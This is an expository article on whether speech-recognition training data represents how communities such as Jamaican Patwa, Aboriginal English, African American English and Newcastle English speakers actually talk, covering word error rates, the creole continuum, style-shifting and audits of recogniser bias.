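# Sociolinguistic Ecological Validity of Speech Training Data

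## What speech recordings must represent, and two ways they fall short

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a recogniser, turns speech into text. Recognisers learn from recordings of people talking, and they work best on people who talk like those recorded. The recordings are ecologically valid when they represent how a community speaks in the situations where its members will use the recogniser. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, listed a "lack of sociolinguistic ecological validity" among the risks of building a recogniser for an Indigenous community.

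Recordings can lack this validity in two ways. The planners may leave out some of the community's speech, such as a regional variety, the way people talk at home, or the forms furthest from the standard language. Or they may record the right people under conditions that make them shift towards the standard.

### How a recogniser learns

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a common design for speech recognizers, which are trained on a large set of recordings paired with transcripts. Software divides each recording into short overlapping frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures how each frame's energy is spread across frequencies. One neural network, the encoder, condenses these measurements. Another, the decoder, writes the text one letter or word fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every letter or fragment that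 could come next, given the sound and the text so far.

Training compares those probabilities with the transcript. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct letter, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training program adds up the penalties over the sentence and adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the total. It then repeats this with more pairs, which contain many thousands of hours of speech in the larger systems.

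A speech recogniser learns grammar along with pronunciation, because its decoder uses both the preceding text and the sound. If the training transcripts almost always have "are" between "they" and "walking", the decoder will tend to output "they are walking" even when the speaker left out "are". A new variety can therefore cause errors through its grammar as well as its unfamiliar vowels.

Some recognisers learn first from audio without transcripts, by guessing stretches that the training program has hidden, and need fewer transcribed hours afterwards. That audio can still be read speech. HuBERT, a well-known model of this type, originally learned from 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading books aloud. Common Voice, another large public collection, consists of volunteers reading scripted sentences, often from Wikipedia. Jurafsky and Martin note that people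 who read aloud without an audience, or who talk to machines, seem to simplify their speech, talking more slowly and clearly than they do to each other.

LibriSpeech also shows how early a recogniser's biases can enter the data. Its compilers ran an existing recogniser on every volunteer's recordings and split the volunteers roughly in half, labelling the half with fewer errors "clean" and the half with more "other". The clean half has better sound and accents closer to US English, so a volunteer could be placed in "other" because of a poor microphone or an unfamiliar accent.

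### Counting the errors

The usual measure of those errors is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It divides the sum by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a recogniser transcribes the Jamaican reference "me a eat di food" ("I'm eating the food") as "me eat the food", it has deleted "a" and substituted "the" for "di". Two errors in a five-word reference give a WER of 40%. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a pilot dataset of two spoken varieties from Cameroon, notes that the rate can exceed 100%. For example, if the reference has two words and the recogniser outputs five wrong ones, there are two substitutions and three insertions, which give a WER of 250%.

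WER counts the two errors in the Jamaican example equally, though one is more serious. Writing "the" for "di" leaves the meaning intact, but omitting "a" can change it. The word "a" marks an action in progress, and according to Patrick (2007), in *Jamaican Patwa (Creole English)*, an action verb without any marker refers to the past by default. A Jamaican reader could well take the output as "I ate the food". WER compares spellings, as Hutchinson and colleagues stress, and does not measure how much damage an error does.

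Jurafsky and Martin collect rough error rates for good speech recognition systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. These collections differ in sound quality and task as well as in who is talking, so the 16.2% doesn't measure the effect of dialect alone. The higher rate for family calls than for calls between strangers still suggests that more intimate speech may be harder to recognize, since both are telephone conversations.

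The gap was far wider for Jamaican Creole, which its speakers call Patwa or Patois. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (Madden, 2025) reported that the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, had a WER of about 5% on English and 89% on Patois. After further training on 40 hours of Patois, a smaller version had a WER of 30%, and even the smallest, about a fiftieth of the size of the largest, had a WER of 70%.

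*TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls in Caribbean accents, quotes a formula from Madden's experiments in which word error rate falls with model size to the power 0.255 and with the amount of data to the power 0.269. Under this formula, doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17%, and doubling the model size cuts it by about 16%. *TRIDENT* cites this as a reason to favour data, though the difference is slight. The formula includes the amount of speech but not who was speaking or how they were talking.

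### Varieties, registers and the continuum

A variety is any form of a language that a group shares, whether or not people consider it correct. The standard is the variety that schools teach and that dictionaries and grammars codify. A register is a way of speaking used in a particular situation, such as talking at home or to an official.

Jamaican Creole grew out of contact between enslaved Africans and English speakers, and in Jamaica today it shades into English without a clear border. Linguists call the whole range a continuum. The acrolect is the end nearest standard English, the basilect is the furthest from it, and the mesolect is everything in between. *JamPatoisNLI* (Armstrong, Hewitt and Manning, 2022), a dataset of written Patois, gives one sentence in all three forms. The last column below gives the word error rate (WER) a recogniser would get if it heard each version and transcribed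 it as the acrolectal one.

| Part of the continuum | Version of the sentence | WER of the acrolectal output |
|---|---|---|
| Acrolect | I'm eating the food that they gave me. | 0% |
| Mesolect | Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi. | 89% |
| Basilect | Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi. | 100% |

The basilectal and mesolectal versions differ in two words, "nyam" for "eat" and "bickle" for "food". Only "food" stays in place between the mesolect and the acrolect. A recogniser that turned the mesolectal sentence into flawless standard English would therefore be scored as making eight errors in nine words. That happens to match Whisper's 89%, and nobody can tell from an error rate that high whether the recogniser misrecognised the speaker's words or translated them.

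Irvine-Sobers (2018), in *The acrolect in Jamaica*, traces "acrolect" and "basilect" to William Stewart, who introduced them in 1965 to describe the speech of Black residents of Washington. "Acro-" means apex and "basi-" means bottom. The term "mesolect" came later. David DeCamp had been describing Jamaican speech as a continuous spectrum since 1961. Derek Bickerton's work on Guyana in the 1970s popularized the model, along with the idea that creole speakers had gradually moved towards English. Other linguists explain the middle of the range differently. Mervyn Alleyne, for example, attributed it to social divisions that existed on the plantations from the start.

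Irvine-Sobers criticizes linguists in this tradition for tending to assume that the Jamaican acrolect is simply British or American standard English, and then defining the basilect as whatever differs from it most. Some field workers have thrown out samples for being "too English". Yet "never" as a plain past negative, as in "I never borrowed it", occurs across the whole Jamaican range, including in the speech of people whom everyone regards as speaking the local standard. Planners who sort recordings by a foreign standard will misclassify these speakers, while accepting only the purest basilect will produce a collection of speech that hardly anyone uses.

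Most Jamaican speech falls in the middle of the creole continuum. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on Jamaican puts speakers of the basilect and mesolect together at over 80% of the population, and Patrick holds that most Jamaicans speak the mesolect. Every speaker in his earlier field study used both unmarked past verbs and verbs with the English "-ed". He calls the pure basilect a modern abstraction that linguists made by ignoring variation.

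Messam and Kennedy (2022) describe individuals as occupying different spans of the creole continuum, and doubt that any one speaker uses only forms from one end. A market trader's range and a bank clerk's may mostly overlap. Speakers use different parts of their range in different situations, so register affects where their speech falls on the continuum. For this reason, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022), in *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, warn developers against limiting creole speakers to one register. Linguists dispute whether a single continuum can represent all the variation, but even this simple model implies that one recording captures only part of a person's range.

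### Aboriginal English and African American English

The continuum also helps to describe Aboriginal English, the varieties of English that Indigenous people in Australia developed and use among themselves. Hutchinson and colleagues report that around 80% of First Nations people in Australia speak it. Its history includes a pidgin that arose around Sydney after colonisation and spread with the cattle and sheep industry. Speakers may drop or add an "h", say "aks" for "ask", double a negative ("never done nothing") or name a subject twice ("My niece, she did it"). Some words come from ancestral languages, such as "dardy" ("good" or "good-looking") from Nyungar in the southwest. "Lighter" forms sound much like mainstream Australian English, while "heavier" ones are close to Kriol, a creole of northern Australia, and most speakers of standard English cannot understand them. Experts disagree on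 whether Aboriginal English is one variety or several. Many outsiders hear it as bad English, and its speakers have faced discrimination in schools and courts, so they have good reason to avoid using it in front of strangers.

African American English (AAE) is the set of rule-governed varieties of English spoken in many African American communities. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (Johnson, Everson and colleagues, 2022) lists some of its common grammatical features: leaving out "is" or "are" (copula absence), using more than one negative in a clause, and using "is" and "was" with plural subjects and with "you". Speakers also often drop a final nasal sound or simplify consonant clusters. No speaker uses all of these features all the time, and people use them more or less depending on who they are with. Much of the research draws on CORAAL, a public collection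 of more than 150 interviews with African American speakers from several places.

### Two measures of distance from the standard

Dialect density measures how far a stretch of speech is from the standard by dividing its count of non-standard features by its number of words. "They walking too fast" has one feature, the missing "are", in four words, so its density is 0.25. Johnson and colleagues count features of sound and features of grammar separately and then add them. In about three hours of CORAAL, from 65 speakers, they found average densities of 0.194 in Princeville, North Carolina, 0.141 in Valdosta, Georgia, 0.088 in Washington, 0.047 in Rochester, New York, and 0.042 on the Lower East Side of Manhattan.

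Rochester and the Lower East Side have almost the same total density, but pronunciation accounts for nearly all of it in Rochester (0.041, against 0.006 for grammar), while grammar accounts for more than half on the Lower East Side (0.025, against 0.018 for pronunciation). A recogniser could struggle with the two for different reasons. The difference could also come partly from the annotators, since separate teams scored the two places. Johnson and colleagues warn that annotators can give quite different density values, though they tend to agree on which speakers score higher.

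Density also depends on what people are talking about. Somebody telling a story in the past tense may go a long time without a sentence in which they could leave out "is" or "are", so their density drops even though their way of speaking has not changed.

The other measure, the rate per opportunity, deals with this by dividing the number of times a feature occurs by the number of places where it could have occurred. Suppose a speaker says "They walking too fast. She is late. He at work." There are three places for "is" or "are", and the speaker left the word out of two, so the rate of copula absence is 67%. The density of the same ten words is 0.2.

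A rate per opportunity covers only one feature, so it would not change if a speaker shifted every vowel towards the standard but kept leaving out "is". It is also unstable when opportunities are few, since two omissions out of two give 100% whether the recording has twenty words or two thousand. Deciding what counts as an opportunity is fairly easy for AAE but harder for Jamaican Creole, where, by Patrick's account, words like "short" normally need no "is" and can take a past marker directly, as verbs do ("im did shaat", "he was short"). Counting a missing "is" there assumes a slot from English grammar that the creole may not have. Density is better for estimating how much unfamiliar material a recogniser will have to handle, while the rate per opportunity is better for checking whether a speaker has changed their speech between two recordings, provided that both have enough opportunities.

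### What "ecological validity" has meant

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" with a much narrower meaning than it has today. He meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates this with the example of guessing someone's age. If grey hair, say, correlates closely with age, it is a cue of high ecological validity, whether or not the guesser pays attention to it.

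Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for the idea that an experiment should sample situations as carefully as it samples people. As *Keep it real* recounts, he thought psychologists applied a double standard, choosing their subjects so that results would generalise to a population but not choosing their tasks that way. According to Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, later writers conflated representative design with ecological validity. In today's textbook sense, a study has ecological validity when its conditions resemble the setting where people will apply the results. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* divides this into participants, conditions and task, each of which should represent its counterpart outside the laboratory.

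Holleman and colleagues object to the modern term, arguing that it has no agreed definition and that critics use it to dismiss experiments without saying what the experiments should resemble. They advise researchers to name the particular context they care about. They also discuss an older definition by Urie Bronfenbrenner that suits speech recording rather well: the extent to which subjects experience the setting as having the properties the investigator thinks it has. A researcher may think of a session as a relaxed chat while the speaker experiences it as a test.

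de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied the concept to language technology. They asked developers to start from a group of people who need help with a task, and to gather data under conditions like those of eventual use. One of their examples is a set of more than 750,000 questions about images. The task owed something to the hope of helping blind people, but sighted people wrote the questions, under instructions to stump a "smart robot". De Vries and colleagues also cite the old finding that people adjust their language to the listener, so data from the right users can still go wrong if those users think they are addressing somebody else.

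For a speech recogniser, specifying the context means specifying the use, and people speak differently in different uses. Hutchinson and colleagues contrast dictation with voicemail. People who dictate know that software is transcribing them and may use fewer informal or non-standard forms to help it. Someone leaving a voicemail for a cousin often doesn't know that software will transcribe it, and is unlikely to change how they speak. Recordings that lean towards standard speech might therefore represent dictation fairly but voicemail badly. Even for dictation, it is unclear whether such recordings are fair, because people may use more standard speech only because recognisers have failed them before. Some speakers of Aboriginal English might prefer to switch out of it when they talk to machines, but there is little research on what they want.

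### The two failures

Hutchinson and colleagues, who were planning recordings for a joint project of Google and the University of Western Australia, describe both failures. Aboriginal English varies by region and ranges from acrolectal to basilectal forms. If the training data contains too little of that variation, the recogniser will fail on forms missing from the data. The gap can be in the people recorded, as when everyone comes from one city, or in the situations, as when everyone reads aloud and nobody talks to a relative.

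According to the passage, speakers may switch into standard Australian English if the recording sessions are not culturally safe, and the data then loses validity. Cultural safety means that the people taking part, not the professionals, judge whether they were treated with respect and without harm. Linguists call the switch style-shifting, a change of variety or register in response to listener, topic, task or setting. Some style-shifting may be hard to avoid in any recording because of what William Labov called the observer's paradox, which is that linguists want speech as it is when unobserved but can get it only by observing.

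Style-shifting is harder to notice than a gap in coverage because it can spoil recordings of exactly the right people. A planner can find a coverage gap by listing regions, age groups and situations and looking for empty cells. After a session in which everyone shifted, the same list looks full. The speakers come from the right towns and community, and the files are labelled Aboriginal English, but the sound and grammar are mostly those of the standard variety. Recruiting more people closes a gap in coverage, but recording them in the same kind of session just adds hours of shifted speech.

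Testing can also miss this problem, because developers often measure the recogniser's word error rate on a held-out part of the same collection. If speakers shifted their speech throughout the recordings, the recogniser may score well on that part and still fail to recognise the same people's speech at home.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue from what linguists know about the community that both failures are risks, but they did not measure how much either one increases word errors. The argument for the coverage gap is more direct because it follows from how recognisers learn. The argument about shifting also depends on the premise that recording conditions move people far enough along their stretch of the continuum to matter. This premise matters most at the basilectal end, where speakers have the furthest to move. If a session makes them shift, the recordings can lack the basilectal speech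 these speakers were recruited to provide.

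## Finding out which speech an existing recogniser fails on

A recogniser for English or a related variety usually exists already, and auditing its errors can show planners which speech a new collection needs most. The auditor runs the recogniser on new speech from the community rather than a held-out part of the old training collection, then compares error rates between groups and looks for the speech features that cause the errors.

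### Running the audit

The audit has four steps:

1. Collect natural speech from the community. It should come from several regions, from older and younger people, and from more than one situation, such as a family conversation and a call to a clinic. Have someone who knows the variety transcribe it as spoken.
2. Label each recording by region, dialect density and situation. Note the speaker's age and gender and the sound quality too.
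3. Run the recogniser on everything and compute one WER for each group from all its recordings together.
4. Trace the errors of the worst-recognised groups to features of their speech.

Voice commands from a recogniser's existing users are poor material for an audit, though they would be cheaper to obtain than new recordings. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, point out that a company's users don't represent the population, since access to phones and broadband varies with age, class and income. People whose speech the software gets wrong may also stop using it or change how they speak to it. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel "othered".

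The sample should include a similar number of speakers from each group, even if the groups differ in size in the community. If a remote region supplies 2% of the recordings, its error rate may depend on two or three people. To see how much the rate depends on who was sampled, the auditor can draw the same number of speakers at random from the group, allowing repeats, recompute the rate, and do this a few hundred times. If the results run from 20% to 50%, the group's sample is too small to compare with another group's.

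Step 3 asks for a rate per group because an overall average can hide a failure completely. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Speech in the test (invented) | Share of words | WER, old version | WER, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the standard | 90% | 8% | 5% |
| Far from the standard | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| All speech | 100% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

The old version's average error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 50% = 12.2%. A developer who sees only that figure can't tell that a tenth of the speech has one error for every two words. The new version has a lower average but does worse for the speakers who already had the worst results.

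Published scores can mislead in the same way. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) counted 61 evaluations on English test collections in the technical reports on a set of prominent recognisers, and only 12 took any account of accent. Meta's developers, for example, scored their MMS recogniser on the whole of Common Voice, where minority accents of English make up a tiny share. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and listed evaluation among the stages at which developers overlook AAE, because benchmarks built around standard American English do not account for dialect differences.

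An auditor can compare group error rates by subtracting or dividing them, and the two methods can rank recognisers differently. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available recognisers on American volunteers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers, at 8.5%, but its WER for white speakers was 2.8%, a ratio of three to one. An older recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, had a ratio of only 1.6 between its worst and best groups, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. By the ratio alone, wav2vec 2.0 looks fairer, even though it performs poorly for every group. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's rate along with the comparison.

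### How missing speech turns into errors

Gaps in the training data produce several kinds of error, and the clearest examples come from Newcastle in north-east England. For *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) ran spontaneous speech from the area through Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, and examined each of its mistakes.

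Many errors came from unfamiliar sounds. In Newcastle, "like" can sound close to a southern English "lake", and Rev AI transcribed it as "lake". It also turned "say" into "see" 36 times and "see" into "say" 17 times. The speakers pronounce these two words differently, but they put the boundary between the vowels in a different place from the speakers the recogniser was trained on. Where speakers replaced or weakened a "p" or "t" in the throat, Rev AI transcribed "skipping" as "skiing" and "Saturday" as "Sunday".

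Other errors came from words that are rare outside the region. A decoder that writes letter by letter can in principle spell anything, but it gives low probabilities to letter sequences that were rare in its training data. Rev AI wrote "gan" ("go") as "gun", "gone" or "can", and "wor" ("our") as "were" or "where". The word "aye" accounted for 38% of the errors on local vocabulary. Rev AI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check whether these words were missing from it.

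Errors in transcribing dialect grammar arise because recognisers favour likely word sequences. In older designs, one component scores the sound and another, the language model, scores the word sequence, and the recogniser in effect multiplies the two scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound fits "they walking" five times better than "they are walking", but the language model rates "they are walking" 100 times more likely. The recogniser then wrongly prefers "they are walking" by 20 to 1, even though the sound was clear. In newer recognisers, the decoder does both jobs, with much the same effect. Rev AI repeatedly changed the Newcastle form "I says" to "I said", which alters the meaning.

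Errors can also spread to neighbouring words. After the decoder outputs a wrong word, it may assign a low probability to the correct next word. An unfamiliar word can merge with its neighbour, as when Rev AI transcribed "me own" ("my own") as "New Orleans". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites earlier work on "be" as a marker of habit, as in "I be in my office", meaning "I'm usually in my office". Two recognisers made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on ordinary "be". A phrase such as "be comin'" could be transcribed as "became", which would lose both the habitual meaning and the tense.

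In the worst cases, a recogniser outputs words unrelated to the audio. Ginjala and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3, the largest of the OpenAI recognisers they tested, on 511 sentences read in Indian accents and counted 495 inserted words, which made up half of all its errors. Loops in which the decoder repeated itself produced 43% of these insertions. It transcribed a sentence about Boyd, a man unpopular with officers, as "the 1st day of the" over and over. On US accents, it inserted about one word per hundred.

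### Will newer and larger recognisers close the gap?

The usual starting point for finding out which speech recognisers fail on is Koenecke's *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, a 2020 audit of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It reported that errors were nearly twice as frequent for Black speakers as for white speakers and rose with dialect density. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the average error rates as 0.35 and 0.19. The share of badly transcribed samples is a better guide to how useful the recognisers are. In samples averaging 15 seconds, they got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of those from Black speakers and under 2% of those from white speakers (Stanford News, *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black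 speakers*).

Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to the sound of the speech, because it was just as large on phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Slides from the University of Washington describe a second check using perplexity, which is roughly the number of continuations that are plausible to a language model at each point. Perplexity was lower for the AAE speech, so its wording was, if anything, easier to predict. The identical phrases show that pronunciation alone can produce a gap of this size, but they exclude differences of grammar, so they don't test how a recogniser handles a sentence without "is" or "are".

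The companies have since replaced or updated the software that produced those results. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. The newest were Google's Chirp 3, from October 2025, and Meta's Omnilingual, from November 2025. In each dataset, the researchers compared the accent with the highest average error rate with mainstream US English, or with southern British English in the dataset from Britain and Ireland. Averaged over the 16 recognisers, the gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

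The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two of the eight datasets. One was the British and Irish collection, but there the gap widened again with each of the latest releases, and with Omnilingual it was back at the long-run average of about 9 points. The other was L2-Arctic, a collection of second-language speakers, where even the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese English had a gap of 10 points. With 16 recognisers, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest decline in the other six datasets.

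Some newer recognisers were far worse than older ones on particular accents. Meta's MMS, whose developers wanted to cover more than a thousand languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than the Whisper version released before it on short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Setbacks on mainstream US English were much smaller. Metzger and colleagues blame this on the choice of benchmarks, since developers notice when a new version gets worse at mainstream US English but may not check anything else. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

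These figures are of limited use to a planner for a community like those in Jamaica or Aboriginal Australia. Seven of the eight datasets cover people who speak English as a second language, with standard speakers for comparison. All the material is read aloud except 22 recordings of people telling a picture story, and one of the researchers supplied the only American sample among those. People reading printed sentences have little chance to drop a verb or use a local word, so the study provides little evidence about basilectal or casual speech.

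Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences. Five of the recognisers use a large language model, pretrained on text alone, as the decoder. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. The difference from white speakers was clear on eight. On Whisper large-v3, the error rates were 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, which were too close to show a clear difference.

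The same test includes three families of recognisers in more than one size, so it provides direct evidence on whether larger models will solve the problem. Size is the number of internal weights, in billions. Each ratio is the rate for the worst-recognised group divided by the rate for the best-recognised group, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

| Family in Ginjala and colleagues' test | Size | Ratio between ethnic groups | Ratio between accents |
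|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.24 → 1.5 | 4.04 → 3.13 | 3.23 → 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 → 1.7 | 3.68 → 3.03 | 2.72 → 1.82 |
| Granite-Speech | 2 → 8 | 2.53 → 2.28 | 3.30 → 3.74 |

The larger version had a smaller gap between ethnic groups in all three families, so there is some basis for the hope. But the gap between accents grew in two of them, and no ratio came close to 1. Ginjala and colleagues also conclude that using large language models as decoders doesn't widen racial gaps. That may hold for pronunciation, but their speakers all read the same sentences, and a strong bias towards standard word order does no harm when everyone follows the script. The test therefore couldn't show whether such a decoder rewrites more dialect grammar than an older one.

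Companies update commercial recognisers continually, so the auditor has to test the version that the community would use and record the test date. Scott and colleagues, for example, published in 2025 but had tested commercial recognisers in 2022.

### Tracing errors to features

The planner can use group error rates to decide whose speech to record. To decide what that speech should contain, the auditor has to examine individual errors, and Serditova and Tang's procedure is a good one to copy. They used software to align Rev AI's output with human transcripts, word by word, for 48 recordings with 83 speakers. Two trained phoneticians then listened to the audio and assigned each error to a cause, following written rules. They coded part of the material independently, discussed their disagreements, revised the rules and divided up the rest. They excluded errors due to noise or overlapping talk,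 and any they couldn't confidently link to a dialect feature.

Rev AI, the best of the four recognisers they had tried on this speech, still had a WER of about 32%. Of the 3,005 errors they classified, 61% came from pronunciation, 20% from vocabulary and 8% from grammar. Another 10% were standardisations, such as transcribing "me life" as "my life", which leave the meaning intact. Among the 12 speakers whose vowels they measured, those with the most errors on words like "face" and "goat" tended to have the most regional vowels, which supports the phoneticians' judgement by ear.

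The recogniser made more vocabulary errors on men's speech than on women's, and local words such as "canny" ("good") and "nowt" ("nothing") stood out among those errors. A recogniser trained on a new Newcastle collection will probably miss these words too if the recordings include few men who use them.

Scott and colleagues also focused on pronunciation, testing recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on speakers from Washington State. Average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for Yakama speakers (a Native American people) and 23% for Mexican Americans. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reports the same ordering of groups for a 2022 study of speech from the region. Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to vowel differences, such as whether a speaker distinguishes "cot" from "caught" or "pin" from "pen".

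Their evidence for this is thin. They had 16 speakers, four from each group, read single words in the frame "write ... today". In Apple's output for the African American speakers, only 13 of 1,854 errors coincided with any of the three features with reported counts. Because the frame never changed, grammar could not vary, so the study can't support their view that grammar matters less than sound.

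Mojarad and Tang designed their study to compare the effects of grammar and pronunciation on recognition accuracy. They chose copula absence (a missing "is" or "are") as the feature of grammar and consonant cluster reduction ("tes" for "test") as the feature of pronunciation. They measured the effect of each where it occurred in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from the CORAAL interviews. An utterance here is a stretch of talk between two pauses, so most are short.

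They divided the utterances into three sets. The first had 4,891 utterances with at least one word ending in a consonant cluster but no place for "is" or "are", the second had 2,706 with a place for "is" or "are" but no cluster, and the third had 2,439 with both. Within each set, they compared utterances where the speaker used the dialect feature with utterances where the speaker did not, allowing for age, gender and differences between individual speakers.

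Five recognisers transcribed everything, with at least 30 seconds of the speaker's surrounding talk as context. Two were versions of Kaldi, an older design with a separate language model, one trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500. Two were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which has no language model, and the fifth was the smallest English-only version of Whisper. The results below are for the sets with only one of the features.

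| Recogniser in Mojarad and Tang's test | Overall WER | Rise in utterance WER with copula absence | Odds of getting a cluster word right, full against reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 2.16 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 points | 2.14 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 13.0 points | 1.56 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 11.1 points | 1.93 |
| Whisper, smallest | 28.5% | 11.7 points | 1.23 |

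Copula absence raised the error rate of the whole utterance on every recogniser, whereas cluster reduction mainly harmed recognition of the word it occurred in. For instance, the larger Kaldi recogniser had about twice the odds of getting "test" right when the speaker pronounced the final "t". Cluster reduction raised the utterance's error rate by at most about three points, and on four of the five recognisers this effect disappeared when the researchers counted each utterance only once.

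The shortness of the utterances explains much of the 10 to 14 point rise for one missing verb. If a recogniser inserts "are" into an eight-word utterance, that one error adds 12.5 points. Mojarad and Tang didn't examine what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing, so we don't know how often they inserted it and how often they got the words around it wrong. There is some evidence that errors spread to other words, because cluster words had lower odds of being transcribed correctly when the same utterance lacked "is" or "are". But speakers may use other dialect features in the same utterances, and the researchers annotated only these two.

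In utterances with both features, the two effects added together. If reduced clusters worsen recognition by 2 points and a missing "are" by 9, having both would worsen it by about 11. Of 30 tests for an interaction, one was significant, about what chance would produce. A moderate interaction is still possible, because the estimates are compatible with a combined effect up to about four points above the sum or eight points below it.

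The result for cluster reduction is less secure than the one for copula absence. Software labelled which clusters were reduced. When two people checked 2,714 of the clusters, the software agreed with one person 64% of the time and with the other 41%, and the two people agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Random mislabelling of this kind makes an effect look smaller than it is. Part of the effect on wav2vec 2.0 may also come from spelling, since it sometimes wrote "test" as it was pronounced, "tes".

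A different problem affects copula absence. The utterances with and without "is" or "are" came in unequal numbers from different parts of CORAAL, some recorded in the 1960s and some after 2015. The researchers did not adjust for this, so the older recordings may account for some of the 10 to 14 points.

In their comparison, the larger version of each pair had a lower overall error rate, but copula absence raised its error rate more. They didn't test whether this second difference could be due to chance, and they included no large version of Whisper and no recogniser with a large language model as decoder. Still, nothing in their results suggests that size alone removes the problem with grammar.

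The Newcastle results seem to point to pronunciation and the CORAAL results to grammar, but the two studies measured different things. Serditova and Tang counted errors, and pronunciation will lead any such count because every word has sounds while few sentences contain "yous". Mojarad and Tang measured how much each occurrence of a feature raises the error rate. A planner needs to know both how often a feature occurs and how much it raises the error rate when it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missing verb adds 12 points to an utterance's error rate but occurs in 5% of utterances, while an unfamiliar vowel adds 2 points and occurs in 60%. The verb then adds 0.6 points to the overall error rate and the vowel adds 1.2. However, the missing verb does much more damage to the sentences it occurs in, and those sentences come disproportionately from the speakers furthest from the standard.

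Mojarad and Tang advise giving priority to grammatical features in new training and test data. This makes practical sense because such features can be rare even in long recordings. Any recording of a Newcastle speaker will contain Newcastle vowels, unless the speaker shifts accent, but an hour of talk could easily contain almost no examples of a missing "is".

### Speaking rate, disfluency and sound quality

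People who talk naturally also talk fast, break off and start again, so an auditor might blame a dialect for errors that these habits cause. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, studied this in 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each spoke for five minutes in a quiet room, wearing a microphone at the neck. The recogniser was CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper adapted to transcribe hesitations. Its WER averaged about 10% but ranged from 3% to 32% across speakers.

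Speaking rate did not explain the differences in errors between speakers. The two fastest speakers had the most errors, but the man with the fewest errors also spoke quickly, and one of the slowest did well too. Disfluency didn't explain the differences either. The man who hesitated most had an average number of errors, because most of his hesitations were "uh" and "um", and CrisperWhisper transcribed 93% of those correctly. It transcribed only 30% to 56% of broken-off and repeated words correctly. The man with the worst result combined many of these with fast, slack articulation. Wormald and Harrington attribute the second-highest number of errors to the speaker's regional accent, as he shortened "the" almost to nothing and had Yorkshire vowels.

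With 13 speakers, these are case histories more than statistics. The four men of white British background had more errors than the nine of Punjabi background, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity. Wormald and Harrington trace much of the difference to the way two of the four articulate. In an audit with four speakers per group, like the one in Washington State, one or two individuals could skew a group's results in the same way.

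People in conversation also take short turns and talk over each other, which raises error rates whatever the dialect. *Decoding disparities* tested recognisers on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. Amazon's general recogniser had a WER of 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of over eleven. The main cause was that the software attributed words to the wrong speaker, even when it had the words right. If the family conversations in an audit have higher error rates than the interviews, the auditor should compare utterances of similar length before concluding that home speech is further from the standard. A separate microphone for each person would remove much of the overlap.

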